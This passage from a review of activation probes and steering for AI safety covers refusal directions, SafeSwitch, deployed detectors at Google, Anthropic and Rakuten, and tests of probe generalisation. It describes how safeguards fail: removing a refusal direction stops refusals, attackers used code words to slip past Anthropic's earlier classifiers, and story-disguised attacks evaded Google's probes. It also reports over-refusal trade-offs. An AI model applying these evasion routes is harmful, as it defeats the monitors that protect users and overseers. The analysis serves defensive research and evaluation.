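The autoencoder clearly helps when the method sets features to zero, but its advantage almost disappears with strong steering. The accuracy figures, which average three multiple-choice tests of general and scientific knowledge, are also a weak check on side effects. The description suggests that the version without the autoencoder set 2,000 of the 2,304 numbers in each Gemma2-2b activation to zero, yet its accuracy fell by only about three points.

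A more serious problem is that the chosen features seem to represent email addresses in general, rather than memorised ones. Leakage still fell to 0.05% when the researchers selected 1,000 features using only about 15 texts (1% of the total), even though the test asked for other people's addresses. If so, the model may also become unable to repeat an address the user has just supplied, or to give a company's public contact address. Neither the leakage test nor the multiple-choice tests would detect this.

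Choi (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, objects that a lower probability for private tokens doesn't prove that an intervention has reached the cause of the leak. This objection applies more to the reciprocal ranks of Dong and colleagues than to PrivacyScalpel's main test, which counts complete addresses. Choi wants researchers to identify the causal pathway before intervening on it. Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach in *PATCH*. They trace the circuit, or connected set of components, that produces a leak and then edit it, which lowered the recall of personal data by up to 65%. They also found that these circuits persist in models that already have other defences.

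### One direction that affects many leaks

*Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* (Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that separate leaks share an internal cause. For each of three kinds of data, the researchers found directions in the residual stream that influence leakage across many different prompts. They subtracted these directions in a version of GPT-Neo-125M, a very small model, fine-tuned on Enron emails. In 200,000 generated texts, the number of different real names fell from 21,651 to 18,089, phone numbers from 1,957 to 1,767, and email addresses from 2,428 to 2,174. Adding the directions instead usually increased leakage, which supports a causal link.

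These reductions of 10% to 16% are modest, but they were larger for some prompts designed to extract data. With a version of the model fine-tuned on another email collection, such prompts produced 45 phone numbers instead of 137. On Enron, phone numbers fell from 2,040 to zero, but the text also deteriorated, so that result is weak evidence of better privacy. Marchyok and colleagues conclude that the directions reflect features common to real and invented personal data. The directions may therefore, like PrivacyScalpel's features, control how readily a model writes a certain kind of detail, whether or not it is true.

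### Harmfulness and refusal

The best-known intervention for harmful requests acts on refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) took 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and, in each, subtracted the average activation for 128 harmless instructions from the average for 128 harmful ones. Removing the resulting direction largely stopped the models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. With the direction added, Gemma 7B responded to a request for three health benefits of yoga by saying that such information could be dangerous.

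*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identified distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, but steering along any of them led to a similar trade-off, in which refusing more harmful requests also meant refusing more harmless ones.

Arditi and colleagues computed their direction by comparing harmful with harmless instructions, so it could represent either harmfulness or the decision to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by comparing activations at two tokens, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn. When the model answered a harmful instruction, its activations at the end of the instruction were close to those for other harmful instructions, but at the end of the prompt they were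 closer to those for harmless instructions that it answered. Activations thus seem to reflect harmfulness at the end of the instruction and the decision to refuse or answer at the end of the prompt.

To test this causally, the researchers added a question to harmless instructions, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than produce refusals. The second is less clear because "No" is also a typical refusal word, so the refusal direction might promote it regardless of any effect on the model's assessment of harm.

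Like Liu and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues found that signs of harmfulness can remain detectable during a jailbreak. The online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that a detector using these signs on Qwen2 correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreak prompts, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. *HARC* (2026) instead fine-tunes the model to couple the harmfulness and refusal directions, so that a sign of harmfulness is more likely to lead to a refusal.

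### SafeSwitch

Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, also treat harmfulness and refusal separately. Their system, SafeSwitch, uses two small neural networks as probes. One estimates the probability that the request is harmful and the other the probability that the model will comply. The system multiplies the two:

p_unsafe = p_harmful × p_comply

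SafeSwitch multiplies the estimated probability that a request is harmful by the estimated probability that the model will comply, and intervenes if the result is above 0.5. If the request is almost certainly harmful but the model is about to refuse, the result might be 0.98 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05, so SafeSwitch does nothing. Two estimates of 0.7 give 0.49, which is just below the threshold.

The probe for harmful requests uses the end of the prompt. The compliance probe runs after the model has written three tokens, because the opening words often show whether it is refusing. Together, the probes predicted unsafe answers with an F1 score above 90% for Llama-3.1-8B and above 87% for three other models.

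When SafeSwitch intervenes, it turns on a "refusal head". This is a matrix of learned corrections, T_R, that the system adds to T, the matrix that turns the last layer's activation h into word scores:

scores = (T + T_R)h

Han and colleagues trained T_R on GPT-4 refusals that include reasons. They compared SafeSwitch with a version that always keeps the refusal head on. The harmful requests in the table come from SORRY-Bench, which covers 45 categories of harm, and the harmless ones are those a model might mistake for harmful. All figures are the percentage of requests that the model answered.

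| Model | Harmful: unchanged | Harmful: always on | Harmful: SafeSwitch | Harmless: unchanged | Harmless: always on | Harmless: SafeSwitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1 | 2.3 | 6.6 | 73.5 | 36.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6 | 2.8 | 11.1 | 70.5 | 40.5 | 61.5 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 71.8 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 74.0 | 30.0 | 54.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 80.9 | 0.8 | 7.6 | 79.0 | 2.0 | 55.5 |

SafeSwitch prevents most of the harmful answers and keeps far more of the harmless ones than the version that always leaves the refusal head on. It still reduces the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answers by 9 to 23.5 percentage points. It has much less effect on ordinary questions, changing accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, by at most 0.05 points. Leaving the refusal head on lowered Ministral's TriviaQA accuracy from 58.4% to 25.1%.

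The false alarms included questions about historical events and about games or films involving battles and crime. The probes missed some harmful requests hidden among harmless ones and did poorly on topics such as financial advice and promoting a religion.

The refusal head also had an advantage in these tests because its training data included refusals to SORRY-Bench instructions. When Han and colleagues trained it only on data from another benchmark, Llama answered 29.6% of the SORRY-Bench requests instead of 6.6%. They restricted only the refusal head's training data, so the experiment doesn't show how well the probes work on unfamiliar requests.

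### How detector errors affect triggered steering

Constant steering can have side effects on safety too: *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that even steering for a harmless purpose can weaken a model's refusals. Triggered steering, which acts only after a flag, limits such effects, but the detector's errors then affect the result:

harmful requests answered = t × A_on + (1 − t) × A_off

harmless requests refused = f × R_on + (1 − f) × R_off

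t is the share of harmful requests that the detector flags, and f is its false-positive rate. A is the rate at which the model answers harmful requests, and R is the rate at which it refuses harmless ones, each with steering on or off.

Take an invented model that answers 60% of harmful requests without steering and 2% with it. Steering also raises refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 60%. If 100 out of 100,000 requests are harmful, the outcomes are:

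| Design | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60 | 1,998 |
| Always on | 2 | 59,940 |
| Triggered, t = 90%, f = 5% | 8 | 4,895 |
| Triggered, t = 70%, f = 1% | 19 | 2,577 |

The third design prevents 52 harmful answers but adds 2,897 refusals, or about 56 for each harmful answer prevented. Raising the threshold, as in the last row, reduces this ratio to about 14 but allows 11 more harmful answers.

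The same formulas give a rough estimate of how well SafeSwitch's trigger worked. With Llama, keeping the refusal head always on cut harmful answers by 55.8 points and SafeSwitch cut them by 51.6, so the trigger caught about 92% of the cases where the head could help. On harmless requests that look suspicious, the always-on head lost 37 points and SafeSwitch lost 11. The trigger must therefore have fired on at least 11% of these requests, and on about 30% if the head would refuse flagged and unflagged requests at the same rate.

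The calculation assumes that the detector's misses are unrelated to the model's behaviour, but Han and colleagues found that their probes tended to do worst on the kinds of harm where the model complied most often. If the invented model answered 90% of the requests that the detector missed, the third design would let through about 11 harmful answers instead of 8. Someone who learns to evade the detector gets the unsteered model every time. NeuroFilter, which blocks a conversation once its score passes a threshold, has the same weakness.

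The measured side effects also depend on which harmless requests are in the test. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) add a refusal direction only if the prompt's activation is similar enough to a second direction for harmful requests. With Hermes 2 Pro, refusals of harmful requests rose from 19.3% to 83.3%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%. But the harmless requests were everyday instructions, which are much easier to tell from harmful requests than the harmless ones in the SafeSwitch test are.

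Other designs change what triggers the intervention or what happens next. Luo, Wei and Zhao, in *Detecting What Queries Seek*, argue that the residual stream mixes too much information for a reliable trigger and use the outputs of the feed-forward blocks instead. *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but* proposes a lightweight classifier that sends only unsafe prompts to a safer model instead of steering the original one. *GAPS* (2026) decides separately for each neuron, steering it only if its current value is more typical of the unwanted property than of the desired one.

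A trigger could also make PrivacyScalpel more selective, but it would have to distinguish a memorised address from one the user supplied. PrivacyXray, which detects recalled personal data, was about 80% accurate on some unfamiliar kinds of data. If a trigger caught 80% of Gemma's leaks, leakage would fall from 5.15% to about 1%, whereas the better always-on versions reduce it to 0.03% or less. With a false-positive rate of 20%, the trigger would also interfere with one in five harmless addresses.

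## Reports from systems in use

Google, Anthropic and the Japanese technology company Rakuten have run detectors based on activations in their products. Their published accounts mix figures from live traffic with figures from prepared test sets. Of the three, only Anthropic reports how often its detector flagged live traffic.

### The effect of rare harms

The share of flags that are right depends on how common harm is:

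share right = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of conversations that are harmful, t is the share of those that the detector flags, and f is its false-positive rate. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful. A million conversations then include 100 harmful ones and 999,900 harmless ones. A detector that catches 90 of the 100 gives these results:

| False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
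|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Catching more of the harmful cases barely changes this. With a false-positive rate of 1%, 99% of a detector's flags would still be false even if it caught all 100 harmful cases.

If every flag blocks an answer, the detector in the first row blocks answers in about 10,000 harmless conversations per million. Adding a second classifier can greatly reduce that number. Suppose a probe sends 95% of the harmful conversations and 5% of the harmless ones to a second classifier, which flags 95% of the harmful ones it receives and 1% of the harmless ones. Together they produce 90 correct flags and 500 false ones per million conversations, and the second classifier processes only about 5% of the traffic. This example may be too favourable, because the harmless conversations that reach the second classifier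 are likely to be the hardest to judge.

### Cyberattack requests to Gemini

Kramár and colleagues used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes use activations from one middle layer and cover only the prompts, not Gemini's answers. Google has since put such probes into its public Gemini products. The researchers say their findings informed this deployment, but they report no rates from the live service. Their figures come from test sets, in which many of the ordinary prompts were real Google traffic with personal details removed.

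A prompt that includes several code repositories can run to a million tokens. At that length, averaging scores across tokens severely dilutes the signal from a harmful passage, and taking the maximum score causes many false alarms. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would raise a false alarm about 59% of the time. One probe that used the maximum score caught all of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the ordinary long prompts.

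The probe that the researchers selected for further tests is a compromise. For every run of ten neighbouring tokens, it computes a weighted average

(α₁v₁ + … + α₁₀v₁₀) / (α₁ + … + α₁₀)

where v is a token's score and α is a weight that the probe computes from the token's activation. The highest of these averages becomes the score of the whole prompt. The researchers trained this probe only on short prompts. Training a similar probe directly on long ones gave comparable results but cost 22 times as much.

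The table compares the selected probe with a linear probe that averages over all tokens and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier.

| Test set | Averaging linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
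| Harmless security conversations flagged | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

When choosing the threshold, the researchers counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, but a false alarm on a harmless security question as less than half as bad as a miss. People who defend computer systems are therefore much more likely than other users to set off a false alarm.

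Even the false-positive rate of 0.7% on ordinary short prompts is too high for a system that blocks every flagged request. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, the probe would raise about 77 false flags for each correct one. Kramár and colleagues therefore tested a system in which the probe passes uncertain cases to Gemini Flash. A prompt that scores below a lower threshold is allowed, one that scores above an upper threshold is flagged, and Flash decides the cases in between. When Flash judged 8% of the prompts, the combination had a lower error than either Flash or the probe alone. Another setting had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

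Neither classifier performs well against determined attackers. The last row of the table covers attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as parts of stories. The selected probe missed twice as many of these as Flash did. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Weapons-related exchanges with Claude

Anthropic's system screens conversations for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how it replaced an earlier pair of classifiers that examined prompts and answers separately. Attackers had defeated that pair by telling the model to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so that the answer looked harmless on its own. The new system judges each answer together with the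 conversation that led to it.

The first stage is a linear probe that combines the activations from all of Claude's layers and scores every token as Claude writes. A running average then smooths the scores. Each update uses only the previous average and the newest score, so memory use doesn't grow with the length of the conversation.

Training such a probe is awkward because the labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful answer may begin with the same harmless sentences as a safe one, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 for those sentences. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the scores over windows of 16 tokens and give the error at each position t the weight

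w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_j)

where z_t is the averaged score before conversion to a probability, and the sum runs over all positions in the exchange. If a harmful exchange has scores of −4, −3 and 5 at three positions, the last one gets more than 99.9% of the weight. The harmless opening hardly affects the training, so the probe can go on rating it as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts most of the weight on the most confident false alarm. That suits a system in which a single flag stops the rest of the answer.

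If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe's score still counts toward the decision because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. In laboratory tests on jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less closely with the Haiku classifier's scores than another language-model classifier's scores did.

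From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, which normally means processing live traffic without acting on it. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the complete system flagged 0.05% of queries. This flag rate is an approximate upper limit on the false-positive rate, because nearly all traffic is harmless and some of the flags were presumably correct. If one query in 10,000 were harmful, at least 400 of the 500 flags per million queries would be false. The flag rate does not show how many harmful exchanges the system missed.

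Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic had reported for its original classifiers. Their figures for all four designs in the study make the probe's own contribution clearer:

| Design | Computation, relative to the earlier pair | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
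| Two language-model classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth of the computation of the single exchange classifier. Using two stages, newer models and a more efficient pipeline reduced computation roughly fivefold, and the probe then cut the remainder by a factor of eight. But the system with the probe flagged slightly more queries than the one with two language models, so the probe's benefit in service is mainly that it reduces computation.

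The evidence on attacks comes from paid testers, not live traffic. They made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The system with two language models had five in 569,000 attempts. That rate would give about 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one is weak evidence that the probe made the system more secure.

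The overall flag rate can also be low while the rate for some users is much higher. For example, if 0.05% of all queries were flagged, and biologists sent 1% of queries but received half of the flags, 2.5% of their queries would be flagged. Cunningham et al. found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did. He et al., who include some of the same Anthropic researchers, note that such errors persisted even though the training data contained many harmless scientific texts.

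### Personal data in messages to Rakuten

Rakuten's detector finds names, postal addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese messages to its AI agents, so that the company can remove them before processing the messages further. Goodfire, which sells tools for examining models' internal states, built the detector with Rakuten. The figures in Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) come from tests before the launch, and Goodfire was reporting on its own product.

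The system labels personal data in what the user has written, whether or not passing the data on would be wrong, so its task is easier to define than those in most privacy experiments. It does not detect memorised or contextual leakage, but it keeps some data from reaching a point where a model could leak them.

The detector uses the activations of a separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside the one that answers the user. Llama reads each message in overlapping pieces of up to 128 tokens. A sparse autoencoder converts each token's activation at layer 12 into a selection from 32,768 learned features. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then labels the token as one of the four types of personal data or as none.

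Goodfire trained only on synthetic messages, to avoid using real customers' data. Real messages differed in length, format and the mix of personal data they contained. On a test set of real messages, the detector with sparse-autoencoder features found more of the personal data than probes on the raw activations did. The probes' performance fell more sharply from synthetic to real data. Goodfire chose the autoencoder mainly because of these results. The autoencoder also helped with Japanese text and when some training labels were wrong, but not with English text alone.

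These results surprised Goodfire because earlier studies had usually found no advantage in such features and had sometimes found that they transferred worse. The company suggests possible reasons, including the large difference between synthetic and real data, the use of Japanese, and an autoencoder with fewer features than in most earlier work, but it has not established which of them matter.

Goodfire also compared the detector with DeBERTa, a smaller language model that it had fine-tuned for the task. The two did equally well at marking exactly the right tokens, but DeBERTa did better on a looser measure, which requires a detector to mark at least half of an item's tokens. Goodfire argues that its approach is more flexible, because a customer can add probes for other properties to the same Llama model with almost no extra computation and without affecting the existing probes.

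The company reports an F1 score of 96% for the detector, compared with 51% for asking the same Llama model to find the personal data. However, only the detector was trained on labelled examples. Goodfire also reports that the detector is 10 to 500 times cheaper than prompting larger models with comparable accuracy (GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1), though one of its customer pages gives the range as 15 to 500 times. Most of this saving must come from using a small model, since probes on Llama's raw activations are just as cheap.

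### Internal monitoring and self-assessment

OpenAI uses activation probes to watch its own models for misaligned or unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists these probes as the first stage of its internal monitoring, before any language model reviews a case.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative from Anthropic in which Claude writes the judgement itself. The system adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should look at the case, and gives a one-sentence reason. Claude has already processed the conversation, so the only extra computation is for the instruction and a few words of output. This is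 still more than a probe needs, but a reviewer also learns what kind of harm to look for.

With Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the other classifier, so harmful conversations that both methods overlook don't count as misses. Anthropic says that since June 2026 the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that its other methods had not identified. The assessment comes after the response, so it can support an investigation but cannot prevent that response. A false-positive rate of 1% is more tolerable for investigations than for blocking answers, although human reviewers could check only the most urgent flags.

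### The privacy of stored activations

Detectors can themselves create a privacy risk if a company keeps the activations, for example to train better probes or investigate a flag. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) recovered most of a 4,112-token medical prompt from the activations of a middle layer of Llama 3 8B, with an F1 score of 86.88 for matching tokens. One possible threat they name is an outside safety auditor who stores activations. None of the four defences they tested fully prevented recovery.

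Stored activations need the same protection as the messages, including limits on access and a date for deletion. Removing names and phone numbers from the saved text does little good if the activations for the original message are still stored. A company can avoid much of this risk by running the probe while the model answers, keeping the score and discarding the activations.

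## Tests on new data and matched controls

Google's probe flagged harmless security questions far more often than ordinary prompts, and Anthropic's had trouble with harmless scientific requests. A detector that reacts to a subject or to certain words would make this kind of mistake. Testing on held-out texts from the detector's training collection can't rule out such a reaction, because the same words separate the two classes there too. Several studies have therefore tested a trained detector on different data without retraining it.

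### Familiar and unfamiliar datasets

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the last token's activations in seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Each probe learned to separate one collection of harmful prompts from one collection of harmless ones, and was above 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two collections.

They then ran the probes on other collections. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them is the share that a probe catches. It ranged from 0% to 30.5% on HarmBench and from 0.4% to 43.4% on AdvBench. On Dolly, a collection of harmless instructions, the probes were right 79% to 95% of the time. Most errors on new data were therefore harmful prompts that the probes missed. Probes on larger models did no better, and neither did probes on the first or middle layer, which were tested on three of the models.

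A classifier that only counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data. Its accuracy was between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%. The test on familiar data is therefore too easy to show whether a probe uses anything beyond wording. The similar accuracy doesn't prove that the probes rely on the same words, since two classifiers can reach the same accuracy in different ways, and Wang and colleagues report the word-counting classifier's results only on familiar data. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found a similar problem in other public safety datasets. On some of them, a probe was close to its best performance after training on only 32 labelled examples.

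To separate harm from phrasing, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts with harmless ones, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the altered prompts as harmful. They also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words in innocent questions, such as how to kill a Python process.

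GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts, keeping their harmless meaning but changing the sentence structure. Accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The researchers conclude that the probes had learned trigger words and instructional patterns instead of harmfulness.

The results on cleaned prompts are good evidence that phrasing matters, but the test probably exaggerates how much. The researchers seem to have cleaned each whole collection, including prompts whose harmful originals were in the probe's training data. A probe that had partly memorized those originals would flag near-copies of them. The recovery after paraphrasing is also ambiguous. The probes classified most unfamiliar prompts as harmless, even in HarmBench, so they might have done the same with paraphrases of the harmful originals, which the experiment didn't include.

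Gemma, Llama and Qwen models classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts correctly when the researchers asked them directly. The information was therefore available in the models, at least when they were asked for it. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) builds on this idea by giving the model a written criterion along with the text before a probe reads the activations. This improved the probes' ranking of malicious inputs even when the criterion contained no attack-related vocabulary. The paper doesn't claim that the method closes the gap between familiar and new data.

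### Ranking and calibration

A probe can have low accuracy at a given threshold because it ranks prompts poorly or because it is poorly calibrated, meaning its scores are too high or too low overall. The published accuracies don't show whether the probes missed prompts in HarmBench because they could no longer tell harmful prompts from harmless ones or because they needed a lower threshold.

In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately. Their detector inserts three learned vectors near the start of the prompt and records how much the last token attends to them. A set of decision trees turns these measurements into a harmfulness score. The detector closely resembles a probe on activations, and the researchers trained it the same way, on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts.

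The researchers kept the detector fixed and ran it on paraphrases, translations and WildJailbreak, a separate collection that includes jailbreak prompts. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the detector's scores and the actual share of harmful prompts. If only half of the prompts scored around 0.8 are harmful, the gap for those prompts is 0.3. The last two columns give the F1 score with a threshold of 0.5 and with a new threshold chosen using labelled examples of the new data.

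| Test data | AUROC | Calibration error | F1, original threshold | F1, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar prompts | 0.985 | 0.045 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| Paraphrases | 0.858 | 0.203 | 0.734 | 0.769 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.366 | 0.559 | 0.664 |
| Chinese translations | 0.802 | 0.247 | 0.731 | 0.719 |
| French translations | 0.778 | 0.232 | 0.688 | 0.749 |

The detector ranked paraphrases and WildJailbreak prompts about equally well, but the original threshold worked much worse on WildJailbreak. Part of this difference comes from the proportion of harmful prompts, which affects F1. When Luo and colleagues gave the two classes equal weight, a threshold chosen on the original data scored 0.790 on WildJailbreak, close to the best possible 0.796.

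Recalibrating on familiar data isn't a reliable fix either. It cut the calibration error on that data from 0.045 to 0.009, but raised it from 0.041 to 0.171 on prompts translated out of English and back. A new threshold also can't help once a classifier no longer ranks prompts correctly. Two simpler classifiers trained on the same measurements, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM), matched the decision trees on familiar prompts, but their average AUROC across the altered data was only 0.55 and 0.64, compared with 0.75 for the trees. Wang and colleagues also used an SVM, so a badly placed threshold may not fully explain their misses.

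### Matched pairs

Switching to another dataset changes the topics, style and length of the prompts all at once. A matched pair changes much less, because it consists of a harmful and a harmless request on the same subject and in similar form. An example is a request to adapt a malicious program for an attack, paired with a request to analyse it during an authorised investigation. A probe that only detects the subject will give both requests a high score.

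Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested five models on 450 such pairs. Language models wrote the candidates, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled every pair. Schwarz trained the probes without these pairs. Each probe was the difference between the average activations for 100 harmful AdvBench requests and those for 100 ordinary instructions. Schwarz set each probe's threshold to catch about 95% of another 100 AdvBench requests, then left the probe and threshold unchanged.

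On AdvBench and XSTest, the AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999. On the main set of 70 matched pairs, it fell to between 0.701 and 0.860:

| Model | AUROC, familiar task | AUROC, matched pairs | Pairs in the right order | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
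| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 |

The probes blocked between 68.6% and 98.6% of the harmless requests, but at the same thresholds they blocked at most 1.2% of XSTest. Since XSTest is full of alarming words, the probes had not simply learned to detect those words. However, they could not separate harmful requests from legitimate work on a dangerous subject, and a company that checked for false alarms only on XSTest would have missed this problem.

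The probes usually score the harmful request in a pair above its harmless partner, but they still block many harmless requests. In three invented pairs, the harmful requests score 3, 6 and 9, and their harmless partners score 2, 5 and 8. Every pair is in the right order, but a threshold of 2.5, low enough to catch all three harmful requests, also blocks two of the three harmless ones, and the AUROC is only 0.67. In this example, the subject changes the score by several points, while the difference in harm changes it by only one. A working system sees single requests without their partners, so it can't use the order within a pair.

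Choosing new thresholds on some of the pairs helped only partly. When Schwarz tested them on the rest, the average of the miss rate and the false-block rate was still 23% to 33%. Other classifiers trained on the same AdvBench data made the opposite mistake, catching only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests while blocking at most 21% of the harmless ones.

### What matched training data can recover

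The activations do contain the distinction. When Schwarz trained classifiers on matched pairs and tested them on other pairs, the AUROC rose to between 0.980 and 0.995 on the three models in this experiment, and the average of the two error rates fell to between 4% and 11%. Classifiers trained on the main set also reached an AUROC of 0.930 to 0.982 on two of the other sets.

A control classifier that used only words and short phrases, with no access to activations, also reached 0.955 after training on matched pairs. Adding activations to text-based classifiers brought no measurable gain. The pairs may therefore still contain verbal clues, such as words for defending and words for attacking, that a classifier can learn from either the text or the activations. The good result after matched training doesn't show that activations are necessary for this task.

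The matched pairs give stronger evidence for using activations when the training data come from elsewhere. Text classifiers trained on AdvBench and ordinary instructions scored 0.976 to 0.987 on the task they were trained for but only 0.535 to 0.567 on the matched pairs, little better than guessing. The activation probes' scores fell far less. Li and colleagues found a similar difference on 800 prompts from an outside collection, half of them unsafe. Their probes for harmful requests had an AUROC of 0.873 to 0.886, while a word-based classifier with the same training data reached 0.607.

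These two comparisons are evidence against the strongest reading of *False Sense of Security*, that a probe does little more than a word counter while using more computation. The two can perform similarly on familiar data, but the probes ranked requests better on new data. They still made too many errors to be used to automatically block requests on sensitive subjects.

Broader training data and a better fitting method may solve much of the problem without labels from the matched pairs. Schwarz assembled 4,082 other requests in 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, and fitted directions that account for how the numbers in an activation vary together. The directions had an AUROC of 0.943 to 0.974 on the main set. With thresholds chosen on the broader collection, they caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests and blocked 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. On the other three sets, they blocked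 fewer harmless requests but caught only 56% to 91% of the harmful ones. The token averaging and the prompt format also differed from the first experiment, so we can't attribute the gain to any one change.

The model can also make the distinction when asked. Qwen 2.5 32B was given 151 of the pairs in both orders and asked which request would do more harm, and it answered correctly in 295 of 302 cases (98%). The probe on the same model ranked only 132 of the 151 pairs correctly (87%). This is more evidence that how well a probe works depends partly on whether the model has been given a reason to judge the text.

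Schwarz fixed the criteria for the "wall" in the title in advance, including a large fall in AUROC and an error that persists after changing the threshold. Three of the five models met all the criteria, and the other two gave mixed results. An automated judge agreed with 94% of the labels but accepted only 72% of the pairs as having the same form, and no second person reviewed the pairs, so they are open to dispute. Because the pairs are synthetic and deliberately difficult, the false-block rates are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would be blocked.

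Wu and Wei used matched data on a much larger scale, with up to a million labelled examples for each of six tasks. In one pair, the harmful request is for a printer that can produce passable twenty-pound notes at home, and the harmless one is the same request for stage money. When a word kept appearing under only one label, they used it under the other label in later pairs, so that no single word would reveal the label.

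On these datasets, larger models supported better probes. The error, E = 1 − AUROC, followed a simple rule:

E = A × N^(−α)

Here N is the number of parameters in billions, and A and α depend on the task and the model family. For true and false statements with Qwen2.5 models, A was 0.15 and α was 0.22. The formula gives an AUROC of about 0.90 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.94 for one with 70 billion. Larger models also needed fewer labels. The half-billion-parameter model, the smallest, needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its best performance, and the 72-billion-parameter model needed about 240. The same type of curve fitted the harmful-request and jailbreak datasets, with different constants. These results are encouraging for a developer who can collect matched examples, although the test examples came from the same process as the training examples.

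### Shortcuts outside the wording

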